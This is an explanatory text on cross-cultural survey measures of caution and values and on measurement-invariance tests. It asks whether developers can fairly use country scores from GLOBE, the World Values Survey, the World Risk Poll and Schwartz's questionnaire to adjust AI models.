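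In the GLOBE survey, middle managers rated how far their society stresses order, consistency and detailed rules, and how far it should. Countries that scored high on one question tended to score low on the other, with a correlation of about −0.6, which would not happen if both answers reflected the same underlying value. On a scale from 1 to 7, Swedish managers gave their society 5.3 for how it is and 3.6 for how it should be, while Russian managers gave theirs 2.9 and 5.1. Sweden therefore avoids uncertainty more than Russia on the first set of scores and less on the second.

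A likely reason is that managers answered the "should be" question with their present situation in mind. Those who can count on courts, contracts and trains may feel that a little less order would do no harm, while those who can't will want more. If so, the Russian score of 5.1 reflects what Russia lacked in the 1990s as much as what Russians value, and it might fall if the country became more predictable. The "as it is" scores have a different drawback, because they describe institutions and habits that managers may dislike. Researchers who measure trained models against GLOBE have to choose between the two sets of scores, and the choice can reverse the order of the countries.

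### Security before freedom

In the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, interviewers told respondents that most people consider both freedom and security important, then asked which was more important. *Freedom or Security*, a personal data project that uses these answers, reports that nearly 75 per cent of Americans chose freedom, by far the highest share in its dataset. The shares in China and Indonesia were among the lowest.

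Like the card of qualities for children, this question makes respondents prioritize. Their answers can't show whether someone who chose security would give up any particular freedom for it, or how much safer they would expect to be in return. The interviewers also didn't define freedom or security. Security could mean protection from crime, war or unemployment, and the ordinary Chinese word for it, *anquan*, also means safety.

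The American answers show that people can choose "freedom" and still approve of a strong leader. Since 38 per cent of Americans in the same wave approved of such a leader, at least one in ten must have done both. They may have been thinking of guns, taxes or speech. A developer can't tell from this question which freedoms a population would want a model to protect.

### Worry about particular harms

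A person's caution also depends on what they think could happen to them. The World Risk Poll, funded by the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, is the broadest source on this. For its latest edition, Gallup interviewed 143,000 people in 140 countries during 2025, according to the foundation's *Global concern about climate change reaches record high*. The poll is part of the Gallup World Poll, which uses random national samples of people aged 15 and over, as the foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) explains.

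Interviewers ask people whether they are very worried, somewhat worried or not worried that each of ten things, such as traffic accidents, violent crime or the water they drink, could cause them serious harm. Their answers are only a rough guide to how likely they think the harm is. Someone may worry more about being murdered than about getting an upset stomach, even if they think the upset stomach is far more likely.

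A second question makes the data more useful. It asks whether the respondent, or somebody they know, has suffered serious harm from the same thing in the past two years. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Quiet Hazards* (2026) gives the results for both:

| Per cent of adults worldwide | Worried | Personally harmed in past two years |
|---|---|---|
| Drought, heatwaves and similar | 71 | 19 |
| Floods, storms and similar | 68 | 17 |
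| Wildfires | 56 | 8 |
| The air they breathe | 52 | 12 |

In most countries, worry rises with harm. The exceptions are Somalia, India, China, Comoros, the Philippines and Chad, where people report more harm than anywhere else but worry less than people in most other countries. In China, 33 per cent said a flood, storm or similar event had seriously harmed them, and 30 per cent of workers said the same of their work.

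Air pollution is the clearest case of worry and danger moving in opposite directions. In the typical country where fine-particle pollution is at least seven times the World Health Organization's guideline, 8 per cent of people report harm and 44 per cent are worried. In the typical country where it is two to three times the guideline, fewer people report harm but 51 per cent are worried.

Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that people get used to hazards they share with everyone around them. Among people harmed by a wildfire, 60 per cent were very worried about wildfires, compared with only 42 per cent of those who also knew other victims. People may also worry less because they are better protected. In Oman, only 33 per cent of people worry about drought and extreme heat, and air conditioning and desalinated water protect them from some of the danger.

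National averages are also a poor guide where the hazard is local. In the United States, 46 per cent worry about wildfires, which puts the country 109th out of 140, but the figure is 83 per cent in the West and 25 per cent in the Midwest.

### Where the measures disagree about a country

Which population is the most cautious depends on the measure. The risk-taking column below shows the average for each country's region.

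| Country | Willing to take risks | Uncertainty avoidance (Hofstede) | Order in society, is / should be (GLOBE) | Freedom or security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.15 | 46 | 4.2 / 4.0 | Nearly 75% choose freedom |
| China | −0.10 | 30 | 4.9 / 5.3 | Near the security end |
| Indonesia | −0.10 | 48 | 4.2 / 5.2 | Near the security end |

China has the lowest uncertainty avoidance of the three in Hofstede's data and the highest in GLOBE's, whichever GLOBE score one uses. China's Hofstede score is weaker evidence than the American one because Hofstede added China after the original IBM study. Chinese respondents also lean towards security over freedom and, like respondents in Japan and South Korea, tend to avoid gambles. Yet in the World Risk Poll they worry comparatively little about everyday hazards that often harm them. A developer could therefore cite a large survey to describe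 the Chinese public as either anxious or relaxed.

The United States and Indonesia score almost the same on uncertainty avoidance but differ widely on freedom and security. Greece looks cautious on more of the measures. It ranks highest on Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance list, and 94 per cent of Greeks worry about wildfires, the highest share in the poll. Europeans on average are also slightly averse to gambles. But in the GLOBE survey, Greek managers said their society had little order (3.4) and should have much more (5.1), so Greece scores lower than the United States on uncertainty avoidance "as it is".

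### How cautious an assistant should be

Giving a model one setting for caution and adjusting it to each country's score would go wrong in medical advice. Suppose a user in Lagos has chest pain and asks whether to wait until morning. People in sub-Saharan Africa are, on average, the most willing to take risks, but that is no reason to be slower in telling this user to go to hospital. In the survey's draw, the odds are known and the worst outcome is winning nothing. The user doesn't know the odds and could die, and the quality of the advice affects what happens. Medical evidence and practical facts, such as how far away the hospital is, should decide how urgent the reply is.

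A person's own attitude to risk matters once they understand the options. One patient will accept a dangerous operation for the chance of a full recovery, while another with the same illness will prefer to live with the symptoms. About nine-tenths of the measured variation in risk attitudes lies within countries, so the model would do better to ask the patient than to look up the country score. The same applies to investments, where financial advisers already ask clients how much they could bear to lose.

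Matching a model's warnings to a population's worries would be worse still. If a model played down air pollution wherever people weren't worried about it, it would give the weakest warnings in some of the places with the dirtiest air. The World Risk Poll is more useful for finding hazards that people may be overlooking. Developers could use it to decide when a model should mention a danger unprompted.

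Someone could reasonably accept a risk that people choose individually but reject one that a technology imposes on everyone, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Suppose a million people each choose to take an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of death for something they want. About 1,000 of them will die. If a single technology instead has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all million, the expected number of deaths is still 1,000, but the risk also falls on people who would have refused it, and if the worst happens, nobody survives to correct the mistake.

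Neither the draw question nor the uncertainty avoidance scores distinguish between these cases. The choice between freedom and security doesn't either, because it isn't about a particular technology or size of risk. The World Risk Poll has also included questions about AI, which are more relevant, but worry about a technology still doesn't show how much risk people would accept for its benefits. For example, traffic accidents worry more people than any other hazard in the poll, but most of those people still use the roads.

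## Testing whether answers are comparable across countries

Comparing country scores only makes sense if people who hold the same view give the same answer wherever they live. A loose translation, a local habit of choosing the middle of a scale or fear of the authorities can make two populations that agree appear to differ. Survey researchers look for such problems by testing for measurement invariance, which holds when a set of questions has the same statistical relationship to the underlying attitude in every group. Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Comparative Research*, call the results so far "disappointing" because questionnaires have often failed the test in comparisons across cultures.

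### How the test works

Researchers can't observe an attitude, only answers. They therefore start from a model of how an attitude turns into an answer:

*x* = *τ*<sub>g</sub> + *λ*<sub>g</sub>·*η* + *ε*

Here *x* is a person's answer to one question, *η* is the strength of their attitude and *ε* is random error, such as a slip or a passing mood. The intercept *τ*<sub>g</sub> and the loading *λ*<sub>g</sub> depend on the country, *g*. The intercept is the average answer of people in that country whose attitude is zero. The loading is how much the answer changes when the attitude gets one unit stronger.

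Suppose people in countries A and B answer a question about personal freedom on a scale from 1 to 7, and their average attitude is exactly the same, *η* = 1. (All the numbers are invented.) The loading is 0.8 in both countries. But the intercept is 3.0 in A and 3.5 in B, perhaps because the translator in B chose a warmer word for freedom. The random errors average out, which leaves:

A: 3.0 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8

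B: 3.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.3

The countries seem to be half a point apart when they don't differ. A different intercept can also hide a real difference. If the average attitude in A were 1.5, the average answer there would be 4.2, so A would still appear to value freedom less than B when it actually values freedom more.

Now suppose both intercepts are 3.0, but the loading is 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B. The size and even the direction of the false gap then depend on the attitude:

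| True attitude in both countries | Average answer in A | Average answer in B | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | B higher by 0.4 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | None |
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.4 | A higher by 0.4 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.8 | A higher by 0.8 |

Adding a constant to every answer from country B wouldn't fix this. Comparing trends would also be misleading. If young people valued freedom one unit more than old people in both countries, the generation gap would look twice as large in country A.

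To estimate the loadings, researchers need several questions about the same attitude. People with a strong attitude should give high answers to all of them, so the correlations between answers carry information about the loadings. If every answer and the attitude are standardised, the correlation between two questions is the product of their loadings. Say that questions 1 and 2 correlate at 0.56, questions 1 and 3 at 0.48, and questions 2 and 3 at 0.42. Then:

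*λ*<sub>1</sub>² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64, so *λ*<sub>1</sub> = 0.8

The same calculation gives 0.7 and 0.6 for the other two questions. In practice, a computer program fits all the questions in all the countries at once, a method called multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis.

Differences in intercepts between countries affect their average answers. Suppose all the loadings are equal, and people in country B score 0.4 higher than people in country A on two questions and 1.4 higher on a third. A real difference in attitude would raise all three answers by the same amount, so the extra point on the third question must come from a difference in its intercept.

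This reasoning fails when something unrelated to the attitude raises all three answers by a point in B, because the result looks exactly like a real difference. If a survey has only one question on a subject, researchers have nothing to compare it with and have to assume comparability. Anyone who compares countries on the question about strong leaders alone, or on the choice between freedom and security alone, is making that assumption.

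### The three levels

To test comparability, researchers first fit a model that lets each country have its own loadings and intercepts. They then force the loadings to be equal across countries, then the intercepts as well, and check after each step whether the model still fits the data.

| Level | What is the same in every country | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which attitude | No scores, only whether the attitude has the same general form |
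| Metric | The loadings as well | Relationships, such as whether age affects the attitude more in Spain than in Poland |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Country averages |

Two measures of fit are common. The comparative fit index (CFI) shows how much better the model fits than one that treats the questions as unrelated, and researchers usually want at least 0.90 or 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit and should be below 0.05.

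Forcing parameters to be equal nearly always makes the fit a little worse, so researchers need a limit on how much worse it can get. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* uses the usual rule, from a 2007 simulation study, that a step fails if the CFI drops by more than 0.01 and the RMSEA rises by more than 0.015. That simulation compared only two groups. For comparisons of more than ten countries, other researchers have proposed limits of 0.02 for the CFI and 0.03 for the RMSEA at the metric step. An ordinary significance test is less useful because, with tens of thousands of respondents, it detects differences too small to matter.

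Large comparisons often fail at the scalar step, and researchers can then use one of two less strict tests. Partial invariance requires equal loadings and intercepts for at least two questions per attitude and lets the others vary. Approximate invariance lets every loading and intercept vary a little, on the assumption that the differences between countries scatter around zero with a small variance. With a variance of 0.05, about 95 per cent of these differences lie between −0.44 and +0.44. Early simulations suggested that this much variation was harmless, but newer ones suggest that ranking countries accurately may require a variance of 0.01 or less, which narrows the range to about ±0.20.

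### Results for the cultural map and emancipative values

Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested the axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map and the newer indices Welzel built to replace them. They found little evidence that traditional versus secular-rational values, or survival versus self-expression values, exist as consistent orientations in people's minds. Welzel's indices did somewhat better, but none of the measures seemed very comparable except among a few rich democracies.

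Alemán and Woods's test of emancipative values covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, and it included just one country from each of three of those zones. It also left out one of the index's twelve questions and reduced the index's four parts to two. In *The Index of Emancipative Values*, Sokolov (2018) therefore repeated the test with all twelve questions and all ten zones. He compared zones rather than countries because Alemán and Woods couldn't get the model to run for 98 countries at once, and because an index that isn't comparable between zones can't be comparable between all their countries either.

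The index failed at the configural level. In every zone, at least one question had a loading below 0.30, the lowest that researchers normally accept. Sokolov could run the model only after dropping the question on men's prior claim to scarce jobs in three zones and the one on free speech in five. In sub-Saharan Africa, the loading for free speech was negative (−0.33), so people who made free speech a priority tended to score lower on the attitude the question was supposed to measure. The part on gender equality also failed, although two of its three questions had high loadings almost everywhere.

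#### Reproductive choice

The part on reproductive choice did much better. The questions on divorce, abortion and homosexuality all had loadings above 0.45 in every zone. This part still failed the exact test, in which the CFI fell from 1.000 at the configural step to 0.911 at the metric step and 0.557 at the scalar step. (The perfect score at the start is no achievement, since three loadings can always reproduce three correlations, as in the calculation above.)

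Sokolov then ran the approximate test on individual countries, one survey wave at a time, with a variance of 0.05. He concludes that reproductive choice is comparable across all countries in the World Values Survey, but with every country included, it passed only in waves 1, 2, 3 and 5. In wave 6, one measure of fit was acceptable and the other wasn't, and in wave 4 both were bad. Wave 4 passed once he removed Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and wave 6 passed once he removed Bahrain, Jordan, Lebanon, Morocco, Pakistan and Palestine.

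In most of these countries, people's views on homosexuality were only weakly related to their views on abortion and divorce. With the loading for divorce fixed at 1, the loading for homosexuality in wave 4 averaged 0.63 across all countries, but it was 0.24 in Saudi Arabia and 0.01 in Pakistan. Sokolov argues that people there see homosexuality as a separate issue because Islamic law treats homosexual acts as a crime but allows abortion and divorce under some conditions. If he is right, the low loadings reflect a real difference in how people think rather than a fault in the questionnaire.

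Correcting for the differences changed the countries' order only slightly. Corrected and uncorrected country scores for reproductive choice correlated at 0.91 to 0.94 in waves 3, 5 and 6, and at 0.82 in wave 4. A developer can therefore say with some confidence that Swedes accept divorce, abortion and homosexuality more than Nigerians do. Small differences are less reliable, particularly where they involve the countries that Sokolov had to remove. His data end in 2014, so anyone using the 2017–2022 wave would need to repeat the test.

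#### Personal autonomy

If the three answers about children in the autonomy part reflected the same attitude everywhere, their loadings would be similar in every zone. Sokolov's results for wave 6 are nothing like that:

| Loading on autonomy | Independence | Imagination | Not naming obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinic East (China and its neighbours) | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Islamic East | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
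| Returned West (formerly communist Central Europe and the Baltic) | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| New West (United States, Australia and similar) | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The autonomy score mostly reflects answers about obedience in the Islamic East, but those answers are almost unrelated to the score in the Returned West. In the Sinic East, naming independence barely predicts whether a person will also name imagination or leave out obedience. Parents there might take independence to mean that a child can manage without help, rather than that the child makes up their own mind.

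Claims about autonomy are therefore much weaker than they look. South Korea and Sweden have nearly the same score on this part of the index, and Nigeria's is much lower, but these scores don't show that South Koreans and Swedes value autonomy equally or that Nigerians value it less. Because the failure is at the configural level, the score's relationships with other variables aren't comparable across countries either. For example, a researcher couldn't use the score to show that education strengthens the desire for autonomy more in one country than in another.

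Answers to single questions can still support narrower claims. Far more Nigerians than South Koreans named obedience, and a developer could use that difference for questions about child-rearing, provided the word for obedience means much the same in both countries. It would be a mistake to use it to decide how much a model should generally encourage users in either country to make their own decisions.

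Some of the failure arises because people can choose only five qualities from the card, which distorts the correlations between answers. If the card listed two qualities and people had to choose one, the answers would correlate at −1 whatever people thought. Ordinary factor analysis isn't made for such data. Sokolov accepts that this partly explains the low loadings, but it doesn't explain why they vary so much between zones. He also cites a study of Inglehart's older postmaterialism questions, which have a similar format. That study used a method designed for ranked answers and still found that the questions weren't comparable across ten Western European countries. Nobody has shown that the autonomy scores are comparable, though the tests don't prove that they differ in meaning. Welzel and Inglehart deny that an index like theirs has to pass such a test.

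### Better results for Schwartz's questionnaire in Europe

Answers to Schwartz's short questionnaire in the European Social Survey (ESS) are more likely to be comparable, because the countries are more alike and respondents rate each portrait separately instead of picking a few qualities from a card. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, tested comparability using first-round answers from 39,596 people in 20 countries.

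The researchers first analysed each country separately. All 21 portraits had loadings of at least 0.4 on the values they were meant to measure. But some values were so closely related that the model couldn't separate them, so the researchers merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, which left seven values instead of ten. All three pairs are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, which fits his theory. The mergers also mean that two portraits per value are too few to measure every distinction in the theory.

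After allowing a few portraits to reflect more than one value, the researchers got a CFI of 0.91 at the configural step. The CFI stayed at 0.91 when they made the loadings equal, so the questionnaire passed the metric step. When they also made the intercepts equal, the CFI dropped to 0.82 and they rejected scalar invariance. The RMSEA rose only from 0.01 to 0.02, but RMSEA tends to be a lenient measure in very large samples. Researchers can therefore study how values relate to age or political attitudes in all 20 countries, but they shouldn't rank the countries' averages.

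Answers can still be comparable within smaller groups of countries. For Denmark and Spain, Davidov and colleagues let the intercepts of five portraits differ and reached an acceptable fit. On the six-point scale, Spaniards then scored 0.91 higher on security, while Danes scored 0.40 higher on hedonism and 0.11 higher on self-direction. But two countries that are each comparable with a third may not be fully comparable with each other. All seven values were comparable between Denmark and Spain and between Denmark and Belgium, but only five were comparable between Belgium and Spain.

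Approximate tests have given more favorable results. *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2018) used answers from 274,447 people in 15 countries over six rounds of the survey, and grouped Schwartz's values into four broader ones. Openness to change, which includes self-direction, was comparable in almost all rounds, as was self-enhancement, which covers power and achievement. Self-transcendence and conservation, which covers security, conformity and tradition, were comparable only among some of the countries. So even within Europe, it is easier to compare how much people value independence than how much they value order and obedience.

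Better questions also make answers more comparable. Schwartz and his colleagues later wrote a longer questionnaire, with 57 single-sentence items measuring 19 narrower values. In *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) report that across eight countries, ten of the 19 values passed the exact scalar test and all 19 passed the approximate one. The samples were small, with 201 to 547 people per country, and most consisted of volunteers with an average age under 30, so the results might be worse for whole populations.

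The most recent analysis, *Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries*, covers 374,565 ESS respondents from 2002 to 2024 and finds that Schwartz's model fits the data overall. The survey has since replaced the 21 portraits with 20 shorter ones and is moving from interviews to online and paper forms. Researchers will have to test the new version separately before they treat a change in scores as a change in values.

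### Other causes of false differences

A failed test shows that something differs between countries but doesn't identify the cause. The causes below need other checks. Some of them can shift all of a country's answers in the same direction, and the test can't detect them when they do.

#### Translation and meaning

A bad translation usually affects one question, so it tends to show up as an odd intercept or loading for that question in one country. To find out what went wrong, researchers can add an open question straight after the original, which is called probing. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a case in which a question about pride in one's country's social security system failed the invariance test. When researchers asked respondents online what they had been thinking of, people in different countries meant different things by "social security system".

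Even a flawless translation doesn't make answers comparable if the concept means different things to people in different countries. Leitgöb and colleagues give the example of happiness, which people in some cultures understand as a personal achievement and in others as closeness to other people.

Probing also works for single questions, unlike invariance tests. It could show how much of the gap between Nigerian and Japanese answers on "greater respect for authority" comes from translation.

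#### Agreeing with everything

Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads to them, either to be polite or because they have no firm opinion. Researchers detect this by including statements that contradict each other. If 70 per cent of a sample agree that men make better political leaders than women, and 60 per cent agree that women make equally good ones, at least 30 per cent agreed with both.

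The equality part of the emancipative values index has no safeguard against people agreeing out of habit. All three of its statements favour men or boys, so anyone who does this gets a low score on each. In an invariance test, the habit would look like a genuine attitude, because the three answers are correlated.

People who tend to agree whatever the question say that every portrait in Schwartz's questionnaire is like them. Researchers commonly correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating from all their ratings, which leaves only their priorities among the values. The autonomy questions avoid the problem because respondents can choose only a limited number of qualities for children from the card, but this format also makes the questions hard to test for comparability.

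#### Choosing the ends or the middle of the scale

Sokolov gives an example with a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). In it, almost everyone in two countries is equally favourable to something, so their answers should be a mix of 3s and 4s and average about 3.5. If people in one country prefer extreme answers, its average will approach 4, and if people in the other avoid them, its average will approach 3. An analyst would see a gap of up to one point, a third of the scale's range, even though the two populations hold the same view.

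Researchers can measure the habit of choosing the end points of a scale by counting how often people do it on many unrelated questions. If a country's respondents do so on religion, taxes and the environment alike, they probably share a style of answering. As a simple precaution, researchers can compare the share of people on each side of the midpoint as well as the averages. Sokolov notes that differences in style between countries are often modest. They are therefore unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Sweden and Nigeria on divorce, but they could easily explain a gap of a few points between neighbouring countries.

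#### Judging oneself against one's neighbours

When people say how free or traditional they are, they compare themselves with the people around them. A woman who chose her own job may feel freer in a town where few women work than in a city where most do.

Anchoring vignettes are designed to catch this. The interviewer describes an invented person and asks respondents to rate that person as well as themselves. Suppose the vignette is about Mina, who chose her own job but needs her father's permission to travel, and respondents rate how much control she has over her life from 1 to 10. (The ratings are invented.)

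| | Own rating | Rating of Mina | Position relative to Mina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical respondent in country A | 7 | 8 | Less control |
| Typical respondent in country B | 6 | 4 | More control |

People in country A rate their control over their own lives higher than people in country B do, but the order reverses when self-ratings are compared with ratings of Mina, the character in the story. The method works only if respondents in every country understand the story in the same way and judge Mina by the same standard as themselves.

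The political scientist Gary King and his colleagues, who developed the technique, tried it in China and Mexico in the early 2000s. Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexicans did, although Mexican voters had just removed a party that had ruled for some 70 years. When the researchers compared each person's self-rating with that person's ratings of the vignettes, Mexicans ranked higher.

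#### Hiding one's views

People may also give a safe answer because they fear the authorities, or because relatives are listening. A list experiment lets them answer without revealing their view. Researchers divide the sample into two groups at random. One group sees four harmless statements and says only how many of them it agrees with. The other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the national government". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, about 60 per cent of people must agree with the sensitive one. If 85 per cent say so when an interviewer asks directly, roughly 25 points of that support are doubtful. (These numbers are invented too.)

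Support for a government can look much higher when people are asked about it directly. In 2019, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg published the results of four list experiments on support for the government, which they ran in an online survey in China. For each of the four questions, support was about 25 percentage points lower in the list experiment than when they asked directly.

List experiments are imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error is typically about nine percentage points either way, so they can detect concealment only when it is widespread. They also produce a figure only for the group, so researchers can't use them to correct an individual's score on an index.

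Sokolov considers a respondent in a mainly Muslim country who privately accepts homosexuality but tells the interviewer that it is never justifiable. He argues that such cases hardly affect the country's average, because few people there actually accept it. He may be right, but direct questions can't establish this, since the average would also be low if many people were hiding their acceptance.

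In authoritarian countries, fear of officials is especially likely to distort answers to questions about the government. Many of the 48 per cent of Chinese respondents who described their country as highly democratic may have thought this was the safe thing to say. Questions such as whether people want their children to be thrifty are less affected, because few people have a reason to hide their answers from officials.

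## Deciding what to do when the comparability test fails

Under the usual rule, researchers can't compare countries on an index that fails the invariance test, which would rule out most uses of the emancipative values index. Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart reject this rule in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). They accept that individuals' answers to the index's questions may not correlate with one another at all, but argue that the country scores are still valid because they correlate strongly with other facts about the countries. If Welzel and Inglehart are right, a developer can use the scores as published; otherwise, the developer has to decide which conclusions the data can still support.

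### Whether an index has to hang together

The invariance test assumes that a measure is reflective, meaning that an attitude causes people's answers. In a formative measure, the answers add up to the thing being measured. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example of measuring alcohol consumption by adding up the units from each kind of drink. People who drink a lot of beer may drink little wine, so the amounts don't have to correlate. If they correlate in one country and not in another, the totals are still comparable.

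Welzel and Inglehart say that their index is formative. They want to know how common emancipative views are in a society, and each part of the index covers a different area of freedom. Welzel defended this position in a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*. He argues that two countries can reach the same total through different answers, which he calls "compositional substitutability", and that the totals are equivalent if they have the same consequences.

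Two further arguments support the country scores. First, individual answers contain a lot of random error, which averaging removes. This would explain why the parts of the index correlate much more strongly between countries than between people. Second, according to Welzel and Inglehart, their value measures account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in dozens of indicators of economic development, cultural history and institutional performance across about 100 countries.

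Averaging across people reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. If these errors have a standard deviation of 2 on a ten-point scale, their average in a sample of 1,000 people will usually be within 0.12 of zero. But if a translation raises everybody's answer by half a point, the country average will be half a point too high however many people take part.

Errors of this second kind can also create correlations. If a habit of agreeing raises some countries' averages on several questions, those averages will be correlated across countries even if the underlying attitudes aren't. In a simulation, Sokolov found that such errors could easily make a correlation twice as strong between countries as between individuals. The effect was smaller in the one real case where he could correct for it, with the correlation between support for reproductive choice and willingness to fight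 for one's country weakening from −0.50 to −0.44.

Sokolov also argues against the formative reading with a thought experiment in which the next wave of the World Values Survey leaves out every question for one part of the index. Judging by how researchers use the index, Sokolov thinks they could estimate the missing part from the other three and would expect the shortened index to predict democracy about as well. The parts would then be interchangeable signs of one underlying attitude, as in a reflective measure. By contrast, researchers would not expect a survey of drinking to get the total right if it left out spirits. This argument is suggestive but not decisive, because the parts of a formative measure may also happen to correlate.

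His second thought experiment is more damaging. An index that combines several separate attitudes can predict an outcome well even if only some of them matter, or if two of them have opposite effects. Sokolov shows this with a measure of effective democracy in 60 countries:

| | Correlation with effective democracy |
|---|---|
| Whole index | 0.83 |
| Choice | 0.81 |
| Equality | 0.73 |
| Voice | 0.58 |
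| Autonomy | 0.57 |

Choice and equality together explain 66 per cent of the variation in democracy, nearly as much as the whole index (69 per cent). The index's ability to predict democracy is therefore weak evidence that its autonomy part measures autonomy.

Substitutability is a problem for a developer even if Welzel is right about it. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, points out that a score of 0.5 could mean tolerance of homosexuality without much support for children's independence, the reverse, or moderate support for both. If all three mixtures lead to equally democratic governments, a political scientist may not care which one a country has. A developer needs to know, because the chatbot may be answering a gay student or the father of a ten-year-old.

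Formative measures can still be legitimate. In *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, Sokolov finds this defence unconvincing for emancipative values but accepts it for the index of authoritarian ideas about democracy. One person may think that religious leaders should have the last word in a democracy, and another that the army should. Neither belief implies the other, but someone who holds both is further from the scholarly definition of democracy than someone who holds one, so it makes sense to count such beliefs even if they don't correlate.

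### When nearly everyone gives the same answer

In 2021, Welzel and colleagues added that a test can fail for purely arithmetical reasons. Survey scales are closed, so respondents can't go beyond the lowest or highest answer. Where nearly everybody chooses the lowest answer, there is hardly any variation to correlate with anything else.

A yes/no example shows the effect. In both of these invented countries, everyone who accepts homosexuality also accepts divorce:

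| Out of 100 people | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 50 | 2 |
| Accept divorce only | 10 | 28 |
| Accept homosexuality only | 0 | 0 |
| Accept neither | 40 | 70 |

The correlation between two yes/no answers is the share who say yes to both, minus the share expected by chance, divided by the spread of the answers:

A: (0.50 − 0.60 × 0.50) / √(0.60 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50) = 0.82

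B: (0.02 − 0.30 × 0.02) / √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 0.22

In country B, where 30 per cent accept divorce and 2 per cent accept homosexuality, the correlation between the two answers can't be higher than 0.22. Factor loadings depend on such correlations, so an ordinary test would indicate that the questions work differently in the two countries, even though people in both connect the issues in the same way.

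This could also explain Sokolov's result in Pakistan. Views on homosexuality may seem unrelated to views on divorce and abortion there because too few people accept homosexuality for any relationship to show. In *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research*, Zhirkov and Welzel study the same three questions and attribute most of the differences between countries to answers being more spread out in some countries than in others.

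Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that statistical models for ordered answers already deal with this. Such a model assumes that each person has a leaning on a continuous scale and says yes once it passes a threshold. It then estimates the correlation between the leanings rather than between the recorded answers. In the example, it would find a very strong relationship in both countries, though the estimate for B would be based on only two people.

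Sokolov had used a model of this kind for the nine questions about autonomy, equality and voice, and they still failed the comparability test. So closed scales don't readily explain the failure of the autonomy part. They better explain the trouble with reproductive choice, where respondents answer on ten-point scales that he treated as continuous.

Models for ordered answers may not fully solve the problem, however. Kusano, Napier and Jost used one in *The mismeasure of culture* (2025) to study a questionnaire on whether people think their society is fair. They sorted 30 countries by how much answers varied within each. The model fitted poorly in the six countries with the least variation, including Serbia and Lebanon, and acceptably in the six with the most. But the second group included the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand, so a shared language may have contributed to the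 better fit.

In *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert restate the arithmetical argument with a mathematical proof. The argument gives developers a good reason not to conclude from a failed test that people misunderstood the questions. It doesn't show that the scores are comparable, because a bad translation and a closed scale can both affect the scores in the same country.

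### Whether outside evidence can replace the test

Welzel and his colleagues say that if the test is inconclusive, researchers should check whether country scores correlate with outside measures as theory predicts. Meuleman and colleagues object that this is circular, because a correlation between countries' scores on emancipative values and their levels of democracy is informative only if the scores are already comparable.

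Errors can even strengthen such a correlation. For example, people in authoritarian countries might hide their liberal views from interviewers, though whether they do so on these questions is uncertain. Their countries' emancipative scores would then be too low where democracy is weakest, and the index would seem to predict democracy better than it does. *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2022) supports this objection with simulations, earlier research on intelligence and answering styles, and the reproductive choice questions from the World Values Survey.

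Kusano and colleagues nevertheless defend using outside evidence. They argue that researchers developed invariance testing to make individual selection fair, for example in intelligence tests, where group differences were a nuisance to remove. Researchers who compare cultures, they say, are looking for those differences. In their data, countries' average belief that society is fair correlated at 0.60 with the World Bank's indicators of good governance.

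Kusano and colleagues also tried to correct the scores by alignment. This method first lets each country have its own loadings and intercepts, then looks for country averages that make as many of these as possible nearly equal. The correction reduced the standard deviation between countries from 0.70 to 0.14 and put Serbia, Greece and Turkey slightly above India. The corrected scores correlated less strongly with governance and social mobility than the original scores did. The researchers conclude that it is better to use the uncorrected scores.

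*The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on the paper by Kusano and colleagues, agrees that a failed test shouldn't automatically end a comparison. But in a simulation modelled on their data, differences in intercepts generally weakened correlations with outside measures and made them unstable. Bias in the same direction as the real differences strengthened the correlations, while bias in the opposite direction hid them. Researchers therefore can't use a high correlation to decide which scores to trust. Kusano and colleagues had adjusted for the age and sex of each country's sample, but the commentary argues that this doesn't correct bias in individual questions.

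Part of the disagreement is about what counts as bias. Kusano and colleagues describe a dispute over Libya, where the law criminalises same-sex relationships and an overwhelming majority of respondents reject homosexuality. Fischer and colleagues count the law's effect on answers as bias, because people may be unwilling to endorse something illegal. Welzel and his co-authors see the law as part of the culture the survey should capture. The reading that suits a developer depends on whether the model needs to predict public reactions or private beliefs.

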